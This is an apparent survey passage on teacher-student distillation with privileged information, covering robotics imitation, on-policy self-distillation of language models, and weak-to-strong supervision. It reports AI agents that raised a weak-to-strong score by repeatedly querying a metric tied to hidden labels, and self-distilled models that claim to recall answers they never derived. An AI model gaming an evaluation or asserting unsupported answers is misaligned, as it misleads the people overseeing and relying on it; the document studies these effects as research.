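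*To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) finds that the choice depends on how random the environment is. In its theoretical model, each observation reveals the true state except with a small probability δ, when it may be misleading. If the state changes predictably, earlier observations help correct a misleading one, so a student with enough memory performs worse than its teacher by only an amount of order δ, however long the task. If the state changes at random, earlier observations may not help identify the current state, and the student's errors can add up over the whole task no matter how much it remembers.

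Their experiments with simulated walking robots fit this. Without added noise, copying the teacher with DAgger gave the best results and took less computing time than reinforcement learning. When they added random disturbances to the motors, reinforcement learning did better, and its advantage generally grew with the noise. Giving the student more past frames sometimes helped reinforcement learning but did not help DAgger.

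Song and colleagues also found that the best teacher for a noisy environment may be one trained in an even noisier environment. They trained teachers with different amounts of motor noise and had each teach a student in the same moderately noisy environment. Some teachers trained with more noise produced better students than the teacher trained in that environment. They suggest this is because noise forces a teacher to act similarly in similar states. A student is most likely to confuse those states, and averaging two similar actions does little harm.

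### Training an expert that the student can follow

*Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) calls a teacher "inimitable" if its actions depend on information the student lacks, and trains teacher and student together to avoid this. A simpler solution is to restrict what the teacher uses. The teachers that replaced Chen and colleagues' map network in CARLA react to pedestrians the camera cannot see and know the exact speed of every car. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) modifies one of these teachers to ignore anyone outside the student's view, drive more slowly at night and in heavy rain, and leave more room for oncoming cars when turning.

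Students of the modified teacher drove better, although the teacher itself drove only as well as before. With the same student network and the same amount of data, the students' driving score on 2-kilometre routes rose from 22.5 to 34.1. This score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and other violations. On a benchmark with 150-metre routes, the score rose only from 83.6 to 84.9, perhaps because small errors have less time to accumulate.

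Nguyen and colleagues had to decide by hand what the student could see. *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (2024) automates this by reducing the teacher's reward when its actions differ from the student's. *RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) instead removes information the student lacks from the teacher's input. One network encodes what the teacher sees, another encodes what the student sees at the same moment, and both learn to produce the same code. The teacher chooses its actions from this code alone, so the student can use the teacher's policy directly.

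Mammadov and colleagues compared these methods on several tasks. In Corners, only the teacher knows which corner of a grid is the target. In TunnelVision, the teacher sees obstacles on every side, while the student sees only what is in front of it and has to turn to look around. CollectHealth is a 3D navigation task. The table shows how often the student succeeded.

| Task | Copying recorded actions | DAgger | Penalized teacher | RAIL | Reward alone |
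|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corners | 24% | 38% | 37% | 100% | 100% |
| TunnelVision | 12% | 15% | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| CollectHealth | 28% | 84% | 49% | 98% | 78% |

When Mammadov and colleagues gave the student the teacher's full view, the older methods performed almost as well as the teacher, so they had failed mainly because the student lacked information. RAIL also depends on preventing the reward signal from updating the encoders. Without this restriction, the teacher's private information leaked back into the encoding, and the student's success rate in Corners fell to 28%.

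In Corners, another network could predict the target from the teacher's code 25.4% of the time, about the chance level for four corners. The RAIL teacher therefore has to search as the student does. A teacher that knew the target could reach it in 4 moves, while visiting the corners in turn takes 16 on average. Both are within the 60-move limit and count as complete success, so the success rates do not show the extra moves the teacher makes so that the student can imitate it.

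## Language models taught by a copy of themselves that sees the answer

In on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), one language model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher receives a problem and its solution, while the student receives only the problem. The teacher is no more capable than the student, so anything useful it adds must come from the solution or another difference in their inputs.

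"On-policy" means the student trains on text it wrote itself. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) traces the idea to DAgger, which trains driving programs on their own drives so that they learn to recover from mistakes.

### One step of training

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, then draws one at random according to those probabilities. OPSD compares the probabilities the model gives when it sees the solution with those it gives when it doesn't. Suppose the problem is 17 × 6 and each number is one token.

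1. The student sees only the problem and writes "10 × 6 + 7 × 6 = 60 + 48 = 108", which is wrong because 7 × 6 is 42.
2. The same model receives the problem, the reference solution ("60 + 42 = 102") and the student's answer. It writes nothing. At each position in the student's answer, it only gives its own probabilities for the next token.
3. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. In the original version, the teacher keeps the weights the model had at the start.

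After "60 +", the probabilities might look like this:

| Next token | Student | Teacher | Effect of training on the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.60 | 0.95 | More likely |
| 48 | 0.30 | 0.01 | Less likely |
| Anything else | 0.10 | 0.04 | Less likely |

The usual measure of the distance between the two columns is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(teacher's probability / student's probability) over tokens drawn from the teacher's column. Here it is 0.95 log(0.95/0.60) + 0.01 log(0.01/0.30) + 0.04 log(0.04/0.10), or about 0.37. It would be zero if the columns were the same.

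Each position is a training example in the reversed setting. The student input x is the problem and the text so far, the privileged information z is the solution, and the label g is the teacher's list of probabilities. Unlike a biopsy result, though, the solution to a maths problem follows from the problem, so a student with unlimited ability could work it out before writing anything and would lose no signal by not seeing it. A real student can't do this, so at most positions the solution is evidence it doesn't have.

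### Solutions, error messages and another model's actions

The main alternative to OPSD is reinforcement learning, usually GRPO, which samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. GRPO gives each answer a single score, whereas OPSD gives feedback on every token.

*One Symptom, Three Levers* reports that OPSD matched or beat GRPO on mathematics in the paper that introduced it. OPSD used one answer of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, and GRPO used eight of up to 16,000. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, rose from 36.7% to 43.9% on AIME 2025, a 30-problem contest, but had fallen to 41.1% by the end of training.

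A later comparison supports the claimed saving but not the claimed accuracy. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, trained models with both methods on the same problems for 50 steps. On four sets of contest problems, OPSD raised Qwen3-1.7B from 34.0% to 38.0% using less than one hour of GPU time, while GRPO reached 37.1% using 114 hours. But OPSD lowered the score of the larger Qwen3-8B from 64.1% to 60.8%, while GRPO left it nearly unchanged at 63.4%.

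Self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO) can show the teacher feedback instead of a solution. The student writes a program, a computer runs it, and the teacher rescores the program after reading the error message. According to *One Symptom, Three Levers*, SDPO solved 48.8% of the problems in LiveCodeBench v6, a programming benchmark, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. But Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* that training and testing used the same 131 problems. The final test included hidden test cases, but the result is weak evidence of how the model would do on new problems.

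The privileged information can also be a record of what a stronger model did. Some companies let users see their models' actions but hide the reasoning behind them. Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) propose π-Distill for this case in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*. In their tasks, such as planning trips and serving customers of a simulated shop, a model has to call tools, for example to look up an order. The teacher sees a stronger model's successful run in one of three forms: the tool calls with their inputs, the tool names alone, or a hint that the model in training wrote after reading the run.

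In π-Distill, the teacher makes the attempts, not the student. Training rewards the teacher for success and penalizes it for actions the student would be unlikely to take, much like the penalized teachers in robotics. The student learns from the same attempts, and the two share all their weights. The usual method imitates the stronger model's full reasoning and then applies reinforcement learning. π-Distill outperformed it without using any of that reasoning. A version of OPSD with added rewards, in which the student makes the attempts, outperformed the usual method only in some cases. Penaloza and colleagues conclude that π-Distill works best when the hidden record is useful and keeps the teacher's behaviour close to the student's.

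### Thinking models get worse

Thinking models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, trying approaches, checking steps and backtracking. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained five of these models with OPSD and tested them on three contests. All five got worse. The largest drop was from 37.2% to 30.8%, a relative drop of 17%, and the smallest was from 61.2% to 60.4%.

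The largest drop was in Qwen3-1.7B, and Kaur and colleagues used this model to test whether the solution was to blame:

| Teacher | Student's average score |
|---|---|
| No training | 37.2% |
| Larger model, without the solution | 39.2% |
| Larger model, with the solution | 35.0% |
| The same model, with the solution | 30.8% |

Showing the larger teacher the solution turned a gain of two points into a loss of about two. The training answers were equally short in every case, at most 4,096 tokens, so their length alone can't explain the loss.

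The harm depends on how long the trained model is allowed to reason. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the OPSD models did as well as the original models or better. With 32,000 or more, the originals kept improving, while the OPSD models only matched them or did worse, and wrote much shorter answers. The teacher, which could read the solution, also wrote short answers, and most of them were right, but the student learned to write short answers more reliably than it learned to write correct ones.

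The harm also depends on what the student writes during training. When Kaur and colleagues turned off thinking in Qwen3-4B's training answers but left it on for the test, the score hardly changed (59.1% before and 59.0% after). With thinking on throughout, it fell to 53.2%. Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, found that the same solutions led to gains when the student trained on short direct answers and to losses when it trained on long reasoning. This held for both Qwen3-1.7B and SmolLM3-3B, a model from another family.

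### Why an informed teacher discourages "wait"

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information*, explain the harm through the signal each token receives. Because teacher and student are the same model in their setup, the signal is

u = log [ p(token | problem, solution, text so far) / p(token | problem, text so far) ].

This is the pointwise mutual information between the token and the solution. It is positive if reading the solution makes the token more likely and negative if it makes it less likely. In the multiplication example, u is +0.46 for 42 and −3.4 for 48, as it should be with a good teacher.

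Words such as "wait" and "maybe" are useful to a writer who doesn't know whether the last step was right. The teacher sees the solution, which shows whether the step was right, so it predicts that the text will continue without them. If the student gives "wait" a probability of 0.20 and the teacher gives it 0.02, u is −2.3, and training makes the student less likely to stop and check. Shen and colleagues found strongly negative values of u for "Wait", "Maybe" and "Alternatively", and strongly positive values for words such as "Given" and "holds", which fit a finished argument.

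A teacher that sees the solution can give "wait" a low probability even after the student has made a mistake. In an example from Kaur and colleagues, the student wrote "But wait" in an answer that ended up wrong, and the teacher gave "wait" less than 1% of the probability the student had given it. A likely reason is that the reference solution goes straight to the answer, and language models tend to continue in the style of the preceding text.

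Even a teacher that caught every mistake would set a poor example because of the imitation gap. Suppose a hundred answers look equally sound to the student, but thirty contain an error, and the teacher writes "wait" on exactly those thirty. The student learns to write "wait" at random 30% of the time, so it rechecks only about nine of the thirty wrong answers. If rechecking takes little compute, the student would do better to recheck all hundred.

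Kim and colleagues measured how a model's writing changes as it is given more of the solution. They used 100 maths problems that were hard for the model and counted how often it used ten words that express doubt.

| What the model saw | Correct | Average length (tokens) | Doubt words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| The solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
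| An answer it had written after seeing the full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The solution with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

The doubt words fell in frequency as well as number, from about 14 per thousand tokens to 5. Kim and colleagues then trained the model on 800 correct answers it had written itself. Its score on AIME 2024 fell from 54.8% to 51.0% when it had written them from the problems alone, and to 20.2% when it had written them with the solutions in view. The training answers were correct in both cases, but in the second the model had copied a way of writing that only works for someone who already knows the answer.

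Training the same model using SDPO with full solutions cut its AIME 2024 score by about 40%, but in chemistry SDPO made answers shorter and better. Kim and colleagues suggest this is because the chemistry data has only six main types of problem, which recur in the test, while the maths data has about 14,000 distinct problems and the test problems are new. On familiar problems, a student can predict what the solution would contain, so it can safely skip the checking.

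### Is the loss of doubt the cause?

Two experiments suggest that suppressing doubt is harmful in itself. Kim and colleagues penalized the ten doubt words during ordinary GRPO training, without showing a solution to any model. Answers became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than with SDPO. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), models were trained on 800 of their own correct answers, which they had written under an instruction not to express doubt. One model's score on AIME 2024 fell from 80.0% to 43.3%, a drop of 11 problems out of 30.

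These results show that suppressing doubt can lower accuracy, but not that it causes most of the drop in OPSD. Kaur and colleagues say their evidence does not establish the cause. Zhang and colleagues found that the informed teacher discouraged words like "wait" both where training helped and where it hurt. They also tried relaxing the training signal on these words, but the student used them about as often as before, so the experiment doesn't show whether restoring them would restore accuracy.

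In Li and colleagues' experiments, thinking models lost 2.8 points on average, but their answers grew 18% longer, whereas those of Kaur and colleagues' models shrank. In one extreme case, Li and colleagues applied OPSD to a model that had just finished supervised training on worked solutions. Its score fell from 34.7% to 2.0%, its answers more than doubled in length, and only 3% of them still had the required format. Too little deliberation does not explain a failure in which the answers ramble. The two groups used different loss functions and trained on answers of different lengths, and either difference might explain the contrast.

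Shen and colleagues tried the opposite remedy, which is to push the student away from the informed teacher. They combined GRPO with ordinary self-distillation or with this reversed signal, which they call AntiSD. These are average scores on five maths benchmarks:

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO with self-distillation | GRPO with AntiSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22.7% | 57.4% | 30.6% | 65.7% |
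| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 47.6% | 51.3% | 45.9% | 62.8% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 40.4% | 43.0% | 41.1% | 48.3% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 62.0% | 64.1% | 62.6% | 66.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 25.5% | 59.1% | 34.5% | 66.8% |

Each figure comes from the point in training that scored best on the same benchmarks, so all of them are somewhat too high. Even so, on all five models, a student that moves away from a well-informed teacher does better than one that moves towards it. AntiSD works only because training still rewards correct answers. Without that reward, it would also teach the student to avoid 42 and prefer 48.

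### Answers, solutions, hints and critiques

If a full solution gives the teacher too much information, showing the teacher less might help. Kaur and colleagues found that a teacher with only the final answer did less harm than one with the full solution, and shortened the student's answers less. But it also gave smaller gains when the limit on thinking was short.

Li and colleagues found the opposite ranking. They trained five models with three kinds of extra text for the teacher and varied the maximum length of the training answers. The table shows the change in average score, in percentage points.

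| Teacher's extra text | Training answers up to 256 tokens | Up to 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full solution | +0.9 | −1.0 |
| An unrelated problem with its solution | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| Final answer only | −3.7 | −5.0 |

The choice of models may explain part of the conflict. At 1,024 tokens, the gap between the full solution and the answer alone was only 0.2 points on Qwen3-1.7B and 1.2 on OLMo-3-7B-Think. Most of the average gap therefore comes from the other three models. Two of these are instruction-tuned models, which Kaur and colleagues left out of their comparison.

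*One Symptom, Three Levers* describes two studies of other kinds of evidence. Yu and co-workers, who used a strong teacher and a weaker student, found that giving the teacher the final answer worked worse than giving it no extra information (59.5 against 63.0 on the C-Eval benchmark). With hints that described each step without carrying it out, the score was 71.3. In our multiplication problem, such a hint might be "split 17 into 10 and 7". The student can learn to do that on other problems, whereas the answer, 102, is useful only for this one.

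Kara and Ersoy instead gave the teacher a critique aligned with the student's own steps. Another model writes the critique by copying the student's correct steps word for word and rewriting only the wrong ones in the student's style. In our example, the critique would be "10 × 6 + 7 × 6 = 60 + 42 = 102". Students of this teacher scored 5.3 points higher than students whose teacher saw the reference solution. A reference solution that takes another route, such as 20 × 6 − 3 × 6, changes the teacher's probabilities throughout the student's answer, even where the student was right. The aligned critique changes them mostly at the mistake.

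Both results fit a finding from an earlier study cited in *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (Koyluoglu, 2026). Self-distillation worked when the privileged information was a rule shared by many inputs and failed when it was specific to one input, such as the answer to a single problem. A student can learn a shared rule because the rule still applies to new inputs when the teacher is gone.

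### What is left without the evidence

Adding an unrelated problem and its solution to the teacher's prompt changes the teacher's probabilities, even though they contain no evidence about the problem at hand. Li and colleagues measured the KL divergence between teacher and student before training. It averaged 0.108 with the right solution in the prompt, 0.054 with an unrelated problem and solution, and 0.016 with only the final answer. A good part of the teacher's signal may therefore be unrelated to the solution's content.

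The training results are consistent with this. When training answers were limited to 1,024 tokens, showing the teacher the right solution or an unrelated one led to the same average loss of one point. With a limit of 256 tokens, the right solution led to a result 1.6 points better than the unrelated one. That difference may overstate the value of the evidence, since an unrelated solution could mislead the teacher as well as fail to inform it.

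Zhang and colleagues used a cleaner control, a teacher that saw no extra text. It could still teach because it had thinking turned on when it scored the student's direct answers. They compared it with teachers that saw the correct answer at six levels of detail, and tested Qwen3-1.7B on 384 problems.

| Teacher's extra text | Average length (tokens) | Student's gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1.80 |
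| The answer to another problem | 13 | 1.67 |
| The correct answer | 13 | 2.41 |
| The central idea | 76 | 2.15 |
| Key steps in order | 284 | 2.80 |
| A polished solution | 526 | 3.10 |
| A summary of the reasoning | 841 | 2.54 |
| The complete reasoning | 4,916 | 2.38 |

More than half of the largest gain came without privileged information. The polished solution added 1.3 points to the gain from the uninformed teacher, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for the six comparisons. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern when they paired a thinking teacher with a student that answered directly. The average score of three Qwen3 models rose from 53.5% to 56.2% with the solution and to 55.4% without it. In both experiments, the student seems to have learned mainly from the teacher's thinking mode, which the student already had.

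The teacher's extra evidence made more difference with SmolLM3-3B. After 50 training steps, students whose teacher saw the complete reasoning scored two points higher than students whose teacher saw nothing extra. After 100 steps, both groups had fallen below the original model, but the students whose teacher saw the reasoning had lost less. The ranking also depends on whether the student thinks before answering. When SmolLM3 had to answer without thinking, the group that had led by two points at step 50 was instead more than ten points behind.

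In an even harsher test, Li and colleagues gave some teachers wrong answers to problems with whole-number answers. Qwen3-1.7B improved from 34.0% to 39.9% with correct answers, and to 40.8% or 42.2% with two kinds of wrong ones. OLMo-3-7B-Think fell from 63.5% to between 57% and 59% in every case. Qwen's gains are weak evidence that the method works. *One Symptom, Three Levers* notes that even random training signals can raise Qwen models' scores, an effect that researchers have not found in OLMo.

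These differences are small for such tests. On a contest of 30 problems, changing one answer moves the score by more than three points, and most of Li and colleagues' results come from a single training run. The results are stronger evidence against a large benefit from the solution in these settings than for any ranking of the alternatives.

The evidence may also help less as models improve. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) takes about 150 places where an answer had gone wrong and compares the continuation the student prefers with the one the informed teacher prefers. For Qwen3-1.7B, the teacher's choice led to a correct answer 63.1% of the time and the student's 57.4%. The teacher led by only 0.7 percentage points for the 4B model and trailed by 1.2 for the 8B model.

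### Dual-Anchored Policy Distillation

A student can also learn to behave as if it could see the hidden solution. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DAPD*, count how often a model asserts an answer it has not derived. On one contest problem about a torus and a sphere, a model trained with OPSD got stuck, wrote that it recalled the answer was probably 36/7, and finished with 43. The correct answer was 127. Across five sizes of Qwen3, such claims rose from 13 to 37 per 10,000 answers during OPSD training, while average accuracy fell from 59.6% to 53.2%.

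Their remedy, Dual-Anchored Policy Distillation (DAPD), tries to separate what the solution says from the effect of having a solution in view. At each position in an answer, the model can predict the next token under three conditions:

- It sees only the problem and the text so far, as it will in use.
- It also sees the other answer. If it is scoring the student's answer, the other one is the reference solution.
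- It also sees the whole of the answer it is predicting, including the part still to come.

Ordinary OPSD moves the first prediction towards the second. DAPD keeps this step and adds two more, called anchors. The privileged anchor moves the third prediction towards the second. Both are made with a complete answer in view, so the confidence that comes from seeing one should largely cancel, leaving the differences between the two answers. The inference anchor moves the third prediction towards the first, which trains the model to rely less on an answer in its prompt. The same weights produce all three predictions, so the anchors also change how the model behaves in use. Finally, DAPD repeats the procedure with the student's answer and the reference swapped.

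When Wu and colleagues replaced the OPSD step with the privileged anchor alone, unsupported claims late in training fell by 45% and average accuracy was 6.2 points higher. The full DAPD method reduced these claims by 73%. On Qwen3-4B, it averaged 57.3% over six benchmarks in maths, programming and following instructions, compared with 54.5% for the original model and 55.3% for OPSD. *Purified OPSD* (2026) instead removes the part of the teacher's signal that a model would produce if it saw the solution but not the problem. It averaged 56.3% in the same comparison.

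On the maths contests, OPSD improved on the original model by 5.2 points at 1.7 billion parameters, but by at most 0.3 points at 8 billion and above. DAPD still gained between 2.1 and 3.1 points on the larger models. These figures probably overstate DAPD's gains, because the final settings for each model size are the ones that scored best on the same contests. The experiments cover only Qwen3, with one training run for each result.

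Wu and colleagues also tested DAPD by replacing the reference solution with a second answer from the student, which might be wrong.

| Model | OPSD | DAPD with two student answers | DAPD with the reference solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 42.0% | 42.5% | 44.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.6% | 65.0% | 65.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0% | 67.4% | 67.4% |

The reference solution added 1.5 points for the smallest model, 0.3 for the next and nothing for the largest. When a program checked the second answer and chose a correct one where possible, Qwen3-4B reached 66.1%, higher than with the reference solution. On the larger models, therefore, almost none of DAPD's advantage over OPSD comes from evidence that only the teacher could see.

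## Strong models trained on weak labels with different kinds of error

In self-distillation, the teacher is as capable as the student, but a supervisor can also be weaker than the student, as when people judge the work of an AI system that knows more than they do. A strong student may learn to reproduce such a supervisor's mistakes. One proposal is to have the supervisor judge using evidence the student never sees. The student then could not predict the mistakes this evidence causes, so it could not learn them.

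Suppose a small language model marks answers to science questions as right or wrong, and a much larger model learns from its marks. The small model has little knowledge of science, so it receives a passage from a textbook or website with each question. The large model receives only the question and the answer. Some passages mislead the small model, but the large model's input doesn't show which ones.

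This is a favourable case for the reversed setting. The question and answer are enough to determine whether the answer is right, given the relevant science, which the large model may already have learned. The small model needs the passage only because it lacks that knowledge. The passage therefore adds no signal that is missing from the large model's input, whereas a biopsy gives a doctor information that nobody could get from the film.

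Withholding the passage from the large model protects it only against labeling errors that vary with the passage. If the small model labels answers as though heavy objects always fall faster, even when the passage contradicts this, the large model will learn the same misconception.

### How much of the gap weak labels close

Research on weak supervisors usually gives both models the same input. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, set the pattern at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family:

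1. They trained a small model on true labels. This was the weak supervisor.
2. The supervisor labelled new examples, and a large model, the student, trained on those labels.
3. Another copy of the large model trained on true labels. Its accuracy served as the ceiling.

They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that copies its supervisor perfectly has a PGR of 0.

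On 22 language tasks, students almost always beat their supervisors, and the PGR of the largest students was often above 0.5. On chess puzzles, PGR was near zero with the smallest supervisors and above 0.4 for some pairs closer in size. It was only about 0.1 on the task of predicting which of ChatGPT's answers people would prefer. Burns and colleagues also tried a loss term that reinforces the student's confident answers even where they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8.

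GPT-4's training text probably contained similar questions, which could make these results too optimistic. Burns and colleagues therefore tested two image models pretrained without labels, using AlexNet, an older image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, as the supervisor. The students reached 60.7% and 64.2%, for PGRs of 0.58 and 0.42.

EleutherAI used a model with half a billion parameters to supervise one with eight billion. The performance gap recovered (PGR) was positive on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. The confidence term helped on 16 of them, but this result was not statistically significant. No other change to the method helped consistently.

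*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports a much higher PGR. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a set of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23 at best. Nine AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days and reached 0.97. The agents never saw the true labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive the PGR, which depends on those labels. When the researchers tried one of the agents' better methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with production training tools, the gain was half a point, within the noise.

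### Errors that the student can reproduce

None of these results shows which of the supervisor's mistakes the student copied. In an appendix, Burns and colleagues describe tests in which they controlled the mistakes. They call a mistake simulatable if the student can predict it.

One set of tests used SciQ, a collection of science questions. A model of intermediate size turned each example into a list of numerical features. Each supervisor was a linear classifier that used only the first k features. The student was a linear classifier that used all of them, so it could reproduce anything a supervisor did. The supervisors learned from 10,000 true labels and then labelled 13,000 other examples.

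| Labels the student trained on | Result |
|---|---|
| The supervisor's own labels | The student was hardly more accurate than the supervisor and copied many of its mistakes |
| True labels with random flips, equally accurate | The student was much more accurate than its labels |
| Labels from a supervisor with 300 features, plus random flips | The student was about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips |

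Training on the mixture removed most of the effect of the random flips (filtered error in the four-part split) but left the 300-feature supervisor's mistakes (inherited error) in place.

Random label flips resemble an ideal case of hidden evidence, in which the cause of the mistakes leaves no trace in x. But Burns and colleagues warn that it is trivial to pick errors that students will ignore, and that random errors are very unlike the human errors that matter for supervising superhuman models. Withholding evidence could make some real mistakes look random to the student, but the test with random flips does not show how many.

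In Wen and colleagues' study, one of the AI agents' methods relies on a similar distinction. It scores each training example partly by whether the strong model's features predict the weak label and whether similar examples have the same label. The student then trains on the better-scoring half. This method reached a PGR of 0.75 on the chat data. Such a filter can discard random mistakes, but simulatable mistakes would pass it easily because the features predict them.

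### Equal accuracy, unequal students

Burns and colleagues also compared six sets of labels with the same accuracy on several language tasks. One set came from a real weak model. For the other five, they started with the true labels and flipped as many as the weak model had got wrong:

- a random selection;
- the longest examples;
- the shortest examples;
- the examples on which the ceiling model was least confident;
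- the examples on which the ceiling model was most confidently correct.

Students trained on the weak model's own labels often improved at first, then began to copy its mistakes. They began copying errors much sooner when the longest examples had the wrong labels, because length is easy to read from x. When labels were flipped at random, students often kept improving throughout training.

How the supervisor's mistakes are spread would also matter when the student can't see the evidence. Suppose each science question could come with many different passages, and the supervisor is right 70% of the time overall. Suppose also that the student has enough data to learn which label is more common for each question, and answers with that label.

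| When the supervisor is wrong | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| With 30% of the passages, on every question | 70% | 100% |
| With every passage, on 30% of the questions | 70% | 70% |
| With 60% of the passages, on half of the questions | 70% | 50% |

In the last row, the student does worse than its supervisor because it gives the more common label every time, even where that label is wrong. Withholding the passages therefore works best if misleading ones are in the minority on every topic, and can do harm if they are concentrated on a few topics.

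In their most extreme test, Burns and colleagues wrote the supervisor's label into the student's prompt, for example as "I think this is incorrect. What do you think?" The average PGR fell from its usual level of about 0.2 to 0.002, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence term. This test reverses the withholding proposal by adding the supervisor's mistake to x instead of removing its cause. The result also suggests that the ordinary results depend on how hard it is for students to predict their supervisors.

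### Mistakes that are costly to fit

When supervisor and student see the same input, the supervisor's label is usually a fixed function of that input, so a fully flexible student with unlimited data would copy every mistake. If a student does better than its supervisor, something about the student or its training must prevent it from fitting the labels exactly.

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain this with neighbouring inputs, such as a review and its paraphrases. If a student gives neighbours the same answer, copying a wrong label on one input makes it wrong on the neighbours too, so it fits the labels worse on the neighbours that were labelled correctly.

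Their bound applies to one class at a time. Let α be the share of examples in the class that the supervisor labels wrongly. Take the correctly labelled examples that the student also gets right. The number c measures how well they connect to the mislabelled ones. If they make up a given share of the correctly labelled examples, their neighbours make up at least c times that share of the mislabelled examples. For a student that always treats neighbours alike and fits the labels reasonably well,

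student's error ≤ disagreement with the labels + α(1 − 3c/2).

If α = 0.2 and the student disagrees with a fifth of the labels, the bound is a useless 0.4 when c = 0. When c = 1, it is 0.1, half the supervisor's error rate. Lang and colleagues also prove a version for students that treat most, but not all, neighbours alike.

Lang and colleagues tested the idea on film reviews. The supervisor was a crude rule that labeled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", and negative if it appeared less often. A student that only counts words could learn these two words and copy the rule exactly, but they instead trained a linear classifier on features from a pretrained language model. The table shows the worst of five training runs, with a somewhat tighter version of the bound.

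| True class | Supervisor's error | c | Bound on student's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative reviews | 11% | 0.85 | 5% | 4% |
| Positive reviews | 33% | 0.50 | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the mistakes on negative reviews but made no net improvement on positive ones, where the correctly and incorrectly labeled reviews were less well connected.

Hidden evidence should improve these connections. If the supervisor reads a misleading passage with one question and a sound passage with a near-identical question, the wrongly labelled question has a correctly labelled neighbour. The theorem assumes that the label is a fixed function of x, so it does not directly cover a supervisor whose answer to the same question might change with the passage.

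A penalty on complex rules can also stop a student from copying its supervisor. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) studies a supervisor and a student that are both linear regressions with a penalty on large weights. The student can beat its supervisor, but only if the supervisor's penalty was smaller than the best value, so that the supervisor fitted noise in its training data. A student with no penalty and more examples than features copies the supervisor exactly, because each of the supervisor's labels is an exact weighted sum of the features.

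Moniri and Hassani describe another mechanism, closer to how language models learn. In a model with easy and hard features, a pretrained student can learn the easy, task-specific ones from its supervisor while keeping the hard ones it already knows, which the supervisor never has to learn.

### Applying Li and Cai's identity to hidden evidence

The students that Li and Cai study learn whichever function in a fixed space is closest to the labels in mean square. Let e be the supervisor's error, g − y. Split it into Pe, the part that the student's space can represent, and Qe, the rest. Let A be the mean square of the part of the truth that the space cannot represent. Writing ‖·‖² for the mean square,

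student risk = A + ‖Pe‖²,
gain over the supervisor = ‖Qe‖² − A.

The student inherits only the error it can represent. In the main part of the paper, supervisors see only x, but an appendix proves the identity for a general space, which can include functions of the hidden evidence. If the student can learn any function of x and nothing else, Pe is the error it inherits, Qe is the error it filters out, and A is the mean square of the signal it loses.

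In the example with the two doctors, Pe = cx, Qe = (a − 1)z + bu and A = 1. The student's risk is therefore 1 + c², as before. The student's gain is (a − 1)² + b² − 1, which is −0.75 for the careful doctor and 1.89 for the erratic one.

We can use the identity to compare withholding evidence with using a simpler student. A simpler student can filter out even mistakes that x predicts, if they are too complicated for it to represent, but it also loses any truth that is equally complicated. Withholding z removes whatever only z can explain, whether error or truth, but the student can still learn everything x shows. For the science questions, x settles the truth and the large model can represent it, so A is zero and filtering out any error only helps.

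Li and Cai also simulated a group of supervisors and compared how accurate each one was with how much it helped a student. The rank correlation was 0.70 when errors pointed equally in all directions and 0.34 when they had more structure. So a passage that makes the small model more accurate may not help the large one. These results assume squared loss and a linear learner, and the experiments are all synthetic, so they describe fine-tuning a language model only approximately.

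### Why unlabelled data cannot show whether training helps

For the same kind of student, the gain can be rewritten in terms of the labels g and the student's predictions s:

gain = average of (g − s)² − 2 × average of y(g − s).

Teacher-labelled data are enough to compute the first average. The second measures how far the part of the label that the student failed to learn was correct, so computing it also requires the truth, y.

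The careful doctor's labels are 2.5x + z + 0.5u. If the truth is 2x + z, the student trained on them is worse than the doctor by 0.75. If the laboratory results are worthless and the truth is 2x, the same student is better than the doctor by 1.25. The values of x, z, u and g are the same in both cases, so even a record of the hidden evidence would not show whether the student is better or worse than the doctor.

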